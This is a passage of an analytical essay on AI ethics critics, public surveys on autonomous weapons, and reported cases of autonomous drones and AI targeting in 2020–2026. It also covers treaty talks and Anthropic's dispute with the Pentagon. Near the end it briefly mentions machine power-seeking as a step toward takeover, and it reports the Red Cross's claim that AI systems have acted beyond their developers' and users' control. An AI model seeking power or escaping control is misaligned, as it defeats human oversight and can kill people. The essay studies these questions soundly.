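The average respondent in every country agreed with both warnings. The critics' combination of views is therefore unusual, and something that affects everyone is unlikely to explain it. The public's agreement about extinction may be shallow, since "unchecked" and "could" make the statement easy to accept. The German questionnaire said uncontrolled AI development "will" pose a threat of extinction, and average agreement with that version was among the lowest. An ethics critic might agree with the milder English version and still think extinction is far too unlikely to deserve attention.

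As the last column shows, people who called autonomous weapons unacceptable in general were fairly tolerant of a particular one described concretely. The average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. The description made the weapon more acceptable because it mentioned defence and enemy units and left out civilians. Even so, in every country this was the least popular of the survey's six military uses of AI. If concreteness alone made people accept a warning, describing the weapon should have increased their alarm.

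People also found the autonomous defence system harder to judge than the statement about existential threats. They could answer that they were unable to assess a question, and in all nine countries fewer people rated the weapon than the statement. In Britain, 767 out of 1,000 rated the weapon and 902 rated the statement. Most of the public evidently doesn't need to know how AI would kill everyone before forming an opinion about whether it could, while critics such as Cristianini want to see the steps.

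Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how several attitudes, considered together, were related to support for the autonomous defence system. Belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor. For each standard deviation by which people rated the benefits higher, they rated the weapon about 0.74 points more appropriate on the seven-point scale. A principled objection to machines that kill lowered the rating by 0.17 points. People who saw greater risks in AI rated the weapon 0.19 points higher, although the researchers had expected the opposite for military AI as a whole. They suggest that such people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it, which is consistent with Horowitz's result. They also suggest that people who see great risks may simply regard AI as important.

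If that is right, people with a low opinion of AI, such as Sharkey and Bishop, should tend to reject both autonomous weapons and warnings about extinction. But the measure of risk combined the existential threat with unemployment, loss of control over our lives and the manipulation of voters, and ethics critics take several of those very seriously. The researchers also measured all these attitudes at the same time, so they can't tell which caused which.

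The same four questions bear on the distraction argument. If people had a fixed amount of worry to spend on AI, those who worried more about existential threats should have worried less about jobs and elections. The four answers instead rose and fell together. The researchers report a reliability of 0.78 for the scale, and for a scale of k questions with reliability α, the average correlation between two questions is roughly

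r = α / (k − (k − 1)α) = 0.78 / (4 − 3 × 0.78) ≈ 0.47

which is fairly high for answers to single questions. Some people agree with almost any statement, and this probably accounts for part of it. Still, worry about extinction usually accompanied worry about present harms and did not replace it. This doesn't tell us what happens when someone reads a new warning about extinction. That takes an experiment in which some people read the warning and others don't. Nor does it answer the critics' complaint about legislators and investors, whose time and money are limited even if their capacity for worry is not.

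### What a study of the critics would need

Surveys of experts don't explain why Sharkey dismisses warnings about extinction but accepts those about autonomous weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka mention research suggesting that AI and machine-learning researchers may dislike the weapons too, but technical researchers are a different group from ethics critics. Hinton and LeCun both signed letters against the weapons and disagree completely about extinction, so even widespread opposition among their colleagues wouldn't explain Sharkey's position.

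A better test would ask critics how likely they think various disasters are before asking what they approve of. Every scenario would kill the same number of people, because otherwise critics might reject the extinction scenario only because more people die in it. The researchers could then vary whether a person intends the harm, whether the text spells out each step, and whether something similar has happened before. None of the experiments above varied precedent or compared intended disasters with unintended ones. The machine's capability should also vary, given how strongly people responded to accuracy, for a total of sixteen combinations.

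There may not be enough ethics critics to divide into sixteen groups, so each would have to judge many of the scenarios. The researchers would also have to disguise the subject, because someone who has spent years telling journalists that extinction is a distraction will recognise a runaway superintelligence and give the usual answer. An unfamiliar danger, such as automated systems that control a country's water supply, would be harder to answer from habit.

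## Autonomous weapons in use, and what critics say now

When Carpenter polled Americans in 2013, they had to imagine an autonomous weapon. In November 2026, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International called the weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The forecast has come true to some extent, but it is hard to say when. From the ground, a drone that picks its own target looks much like a piloted one, and Anews notes that public information doesn't always show what part people played in a particular attack.

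Whether a critic accepted a forecast or a description of weapons already in use depends on when armies first used them. For each reported case, we therefore need to know whether a person or the weapon selected the target, and how good the evidence is.

### Libya

In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council reported that drones had hunted down General Khalifa Haftar's retreating soldiers and their supply convoys during the previous year's fighting around Tripoli. The panel named the Kargu-2, the Turkish quadcopter that Simmons-Edler and colleagues discuss, and wrote that such weapons had a true "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning they could attack without a data link to an operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes this passage.

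That describes what the weapon could do. The panel attributed the pursuit to either ordinary combat drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, without specifying which. It didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone can't attack until an operator presses a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence that contradicts it. We therefore don't know whether a person or a machine chose the targets in Libya. In August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there had still been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly.

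### Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine have used AI for some time, usually under a person's direction. The article *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita explains that an operator picks the target and the software steers the drone over the last stretch. In two attacks, the machine reportedly did more than this.

In 2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware reports that pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had destroyed "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The public learned of the attack only on 10 June 2026, from a New Scientist article that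 the Oxford Internet Institute lists as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

If this is accurate, machines chose those soldiers as targets. But the claim comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones for a living, and the deaths were inferred from pictures taken afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026) attributes the claim to "an official", which makes it sound firmer than it is, while Small Wars Journal sensibly adds "if true". In Kokhanovskyy's favour, the story is awkward for his own side, since Ukraine's rules currently prohibit full autonomy in the final stage of targeting.

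The other attack killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had directed a Russian drone towards a petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The drone's software then chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. The drone missed them, struck the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties.

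The evidence is better than for Libya. Stuart Russell told the Los Angeles Times that the weapons had no antenna for a human pilot and carried a powerful computer with "pretrained target categories". The missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can also fly blindly along a programmed route. But the Ukrainians recovered an unencrypted computer module that contained pictures of the terrain and code. In the experts' view, the code showed that the system had been trained to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Reporters also saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its product.

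Some doubts remain because Ukraine has a stake in the investigators' findings and much of the evidence comes from other drones of the same kind. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed. Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*, a Romanian report, adds that the Guardian counted one death, not three, and that officials from the United Nations and the Red Cross declined to comment, though the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the reports horrified him.

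People had narrowed the choice considerably by sending the drone to that station and training it to look for tanks. The drone probably still counts as an autonomous weapon under the United Nations' rough test, because it selected the particular tank.

The attack resembles Sharkey's warning more than the plot of *Slaughterbots*. A machine of modest intelligence missed a large metal tank and killed people sheltering nearby. Human pilots also miss, and we can't judge from one attack whether machines or pilots miss more often. The low price of the computer supports Walsh's remark about hardware stores. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that in a few years people will be living in the film *Terminator*, a comparison that disarmament campaigners spent years trying to avoid.

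In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously. The Los Angeles Times contrasted their warning with the view of experts who think this has already happened. Both sides could be right about Zaporizhzhia, where the machine killed people but was apparently aiming at a tank. Bakhmut is stronger evidence that machines have targeted humans autonomously, because the drones there were meant to destroy whatever they found, though we know much less about what happened. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher who studies automated war, regards it as "the Rubicon moment".

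### Gaza and Iran

Israel's Lavender and Gospel are decision-support systems. Lavender proposes people as targets and the Gospel proposes buildings, but neither fires weapons. Most of what we know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said it scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them. The army knew from a check that about 10 per cent of the marks were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

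The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It had been more open about the Gospel, which its website described in 2023 as producing recommendations for a human analyst. Both the officers and the army say a person approved the targets, but they disagree about how carefully. Several officers gave detailed and consistent accounts, which makes the claim of hasty approval credible, but outsiders can't check how much attention anyone gave to a particular strike.

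We know even less about the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026. The *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, from the digital rights organisation Access Now, cites an NBC investigation reporting that the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon targeting platform, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped support the strikes. Based on press reports and official statements, the signatories also say that AI tools generated targets quickly enough to increase the scale of the attacks. They acknowledge that much remains unclear about what the systems did.

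Israel and the United States reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. That is about one every

48 × 3,600 / 2,000 ≈ 86 seconds

which sounds too fast for anyone to have thought about them. But many officers can work at once, and armies prepare target lists long before a war. The figure is consistent with hasty approval and also with months of planning.

| Case | Who or what chose the target | Evidence |
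|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | A UN panel described a capability; the manufacturer denies that the drone attacks without an operator |
| Bakhmut, 2024 | The machines, within an area people had picked | One drone maker's account; deaths inferred afterwards |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Software proposed and officers approved | Detailed anonymous testimony; the army denies much of it |
| Iran, 2026 | People formally, with unclear help from AI | Press reports and official statements |
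| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People picked the petrol station; the machine probably picked a tank | Code, wreckage and similar drones; mostly Ukrainian investigators |

The record only just supports the forecast that armies would use autonomous weapons. *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few places but are not yet widespread. Even so, the signatories of the 2015 open letter forecast the timing well, expecting the technology within years rather than decades. If the story about Bakhmut is true, the weapons arrived nine years after the letter, much later than Russell's colleagues in robotics had expected but well before Human Rights Watch had. The forecast of mass destruction hasn't come true.

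### When opposition stopped being a forecast

The uncertainty about Libya makes 2020 a poor dividing line between accepting a forecast and responding to events. If the Kargu-2 didn't choose its own targets, the first known use of such a weapon by an army against people was in 2024, and outsiders didn't hear about it until 2026. In that case, Buolamwini was still accepting a forecast when she endorsed the campaign in 2023. But that also depends on what she believed at the time. Newspapers around the world reported the Libyan story in 2021, often with more confidence than the panel had shown, and anyone who followed AI could have concluded that killer robots were already in use.

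By 2026 it was clear that autonomous weapons existed. In its June paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC wrote that they "are already a reality". A critic who warns about them now and calls extinction a distraction is therefore consistent. It is harder to explain the people who took a position earlier, such as Sharkey in 2007 and Suchman in 2015. Asking today's critics about autonomous weapons won't identify more of these people, since most would presumably oppose the weapons, and many may sincerely remember having always done so.

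Jenkins used to think activists were racing to ban the weapons before anyone showed that they were useful. He now thinks "those looking for a ban have basically lost that race". A treaty could still come, as the landmine treaty did, but it would no longer be a preemptive ban.

### From killer robots to language models

As autonomous weapons came into use, many critics turned to software that helps people choose targets. The academics who supported Google's employees in 2018 were already objecting to software that labelled drone footage, but critics now give such software higher priority. Roth makes the distraction argument again in complaining about the Geneva talks, but this time autonomous weapons are the remote concern that draws attention away from people who are dying now.

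*Mind the Gap*, the 2024 AI Now paper by Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of Signal, makes the same argument. The "hypothetical and narrow themes" they criticize are mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that someone might build with AI's help. They argue that policies designed around this fear, such as limits on computing power or on releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), do nothing about armies that already use AI to find targets. They also warn that using a commercial model in a military system gives an enemy new ways to attack that system.

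Their complaint is evidence about the three explanations. A terrorist who builds a biological weapon with AI is a human deployer, and both biological weapons and the treaty against them have a long history. If critics needed only a culprit or a precedent, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker should have found this danger about as worrying as military targeting. Instead they class it as hypothetical. They don't call it impossible, and they might well accept the warning if it took up less of the debate. Still, they seem to care most about whether anyone is using the technology yet.

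The critics accept some forecasts. They argue, for instance, that personal data in commercial models may help hostile states acquire military AI. This prediction extends an existing practice and doesn't require the technology to improve much.

### The joint statement of June 2026

The most ambitious protest so far is the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which Access Now wrote with Amnesty International. Access Now lists it under 15 June 2026, though the page itself is undated. The statement mentions a letter that Google employees sent on 27 April and correspondence that Amnesty International opened with OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May. OpenAI had replied by the time the statement came out, but Anthropic had not. Access Now's *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare* (2026) closed on 22 June.

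The signatories want companies to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They ask companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law, and not to sell systems that generate targets or track people by their faces and bodies. They also want companies to withhold language models from military decision-making, even for non-lethal purposes, until accountability and meaningful human control are possible. They call on states to stop using AI in targeting and to disclose how they are using it in current wars.

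This goes well beyond a ban on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots has long wanted meaningful human control over the weapons that remain legal, but the signatories hold that such control is not possible with these systems at present. They deny that "a purported 'human in the loop'" could make them acceptable. An officer who must review targets very quickly will tend to approve whatever the machine proposes, because the proposal looks objective and disagreeing takes time. On this view, Lavender and an autonomous drone do much the same thing, and the officer mostly makes the result look like a human decision.

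This claim has some merit, but whether an officer's approval is a formality depends on how much time and information the officer has. An army could in principle give an analyst a day to examine each suggestion. The signatories would probably answer that armies buy the software to go faster, so none will do this in practice. The signatories do qualify their claim with "at present" and "currently", which leaves them some room.

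The signatories also object to more accurate systems, because these would still make killing faster and leave nobody clearly responsible for it. In the experiments on public opinion, though, many people accepted an autonomous drone once they read that it made fewer mistakes. The signatories want courts to hold those who deploy the systems criminally responsible. Like Asaro, they want someone held responsible even though they predict that the technology will make it hard to establish who that is.

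Access Now's press release, *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, mentions "more than 200" signatories, but the published list has 302, of which 137 are organisations and 165 are individuals. The organisations include Stop Killer Robots, several of its national groups, and Article 36. Elke Schwarz signed as a member of ICRAC. People who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years were now applying their argument to weapons that a person formally controls.

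The individuals include Abeba Birhane of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Virginia Dignum of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University, both well-known researchers on the social effects of AI. About a third of the individuals list Google or Google DeepMind as their employer, another seven list OpenAI, and none list Anthropic. One DeepMind signatory is an Alexander Turner, presumably the researcher whose proofs suggest that many goals would lead a capable machine to seek power. Power-seeking is a step in the takeover scenario, so the list probably includes people who take the scenario seriously.

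AI Now, DAIR and Human Rights Watch are not on the list, even though Amnesty, Human Rights Watch's usual partner, helped to write the text. None of the critics who clearly dismissed extinction in earlier years signed as individuals. Their absence isn't evidence that they disagree, because the form was open only briefly and some may never have seen it, but it limits what we can learn from the list. The text doesn't mention extinction, and almost everything in it concerns wars that had already begun. Birhane's signature therefore shows what she thinks of military AI in 2026, not whether she accepts forecasts.

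### Anthropic's refusal

The signatories had found unexpected support for part of their case from Anthropic, which held a contract with the US Defense Department but would not let it use the company's products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of American citizens. On 27 February 2026 the department rejected these conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the armed forces. He soon reached an agreement with OpenAI that allows "any lawful use". This account comes from Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

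Anthropic's stated reason was that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. It didn't want to supply a product that would endanger American soldiers and civilians. This objection is close to Sharkey's about the robots of 2007, and a company that expects rapid progress could drop it within a few years.

Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 extinction statement, which Sharkey rejected. So a person can think AI is too unreliable to aim a weapon without thinking it will always be stupid. Sharkey's low opinion of machines may explain why he rejected the statement and why he fears armed robots, but many people who don't hold that opinion also fear them.

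Human Rights Watch sided with Anthropic on this issue. It was alarmed that a January memo apparently removed the Pentagon's requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its objections were broader than Anthropic's. It argued that the weapons would miss subtle signs of what people intend, that their opacity would make it hard to hold operators or developers to account, and that biased algorithms could do disproportionate harm to women, people of colour and people with disabilities. AI ethics critics have long raised this concern about bias.

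The joint statement is less favorable to Anthropic. Its signatories quote the company's admission as evidence that the technology is unfit for war, but they also name Claude among the systems reportedly used against Iran. Helping people choose targets was not one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Human Rights Watch saw the dispute as being about a limit that governments should defend, but most of what the signatories oppose falls outside that limit. The signatories also took the dispute as proof that a company may have little control over its product once it signs a military contract.

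Daniel Leufer of Access Now was blunter and told AI companies to stop their "hollow ethical posturing". His colleague Giulio Coppi complained that companies escape normal testing by claiming that their technology is too new and complex to be treated like other military systems. Coppi thinks it is like any other system and should either protect civilians or not exist. "Stochastic Parrots" and other critiques have long urged people to see AI this way, as a product whose makers must answer for it. This view leads naturally to demands on companies and armies, but is less useful to anyone who worries that a product might act against its makers' wishes.

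### Two more years in Geneva

Campaigners hoped that the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, would turn the experts' agreed report into a treaty. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted one year of negotiations on a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The conference ran past its deadline into early Saturday, 21 November, and ended with a two-year mandate. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

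The experts will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, and whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that this possibility was "still open". Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. But the CCW works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and Israel, which opposed binding rules, could block them despite that majority. The Red Cross regretted a missed "opportunity", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that promotes international law, described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", Africanews reports.

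After twelve years of talks, governments hadn't even agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the states that resisted include some of the largest arms producers. This weakens one argument critics can make for treating these weapons differently from AI extinction, which is that governments know how to control weapons but nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. A treaty may still come, but for now the argument depends mainly on older treaties about weapons that armies wanted less.

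Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have also begun to use an argument from the extinction warnings. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports the Red Cross as saying that concern had sharpened during 2026 as AI systems showed that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. Losing control of a system is a central step in the extinction scenario, although the feared result here is a weapon that strikes the wrong people, not the end of humanity. Someone who believes that machines only do what people direct can support a treaty but can't accept this reason for it.

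Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups have framed the debate as existential. In the joint release before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of the "existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems". She may have meant only that the dangers are very grave. But three years earlier, Buolamwini had praised the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for avoiding existential claims.
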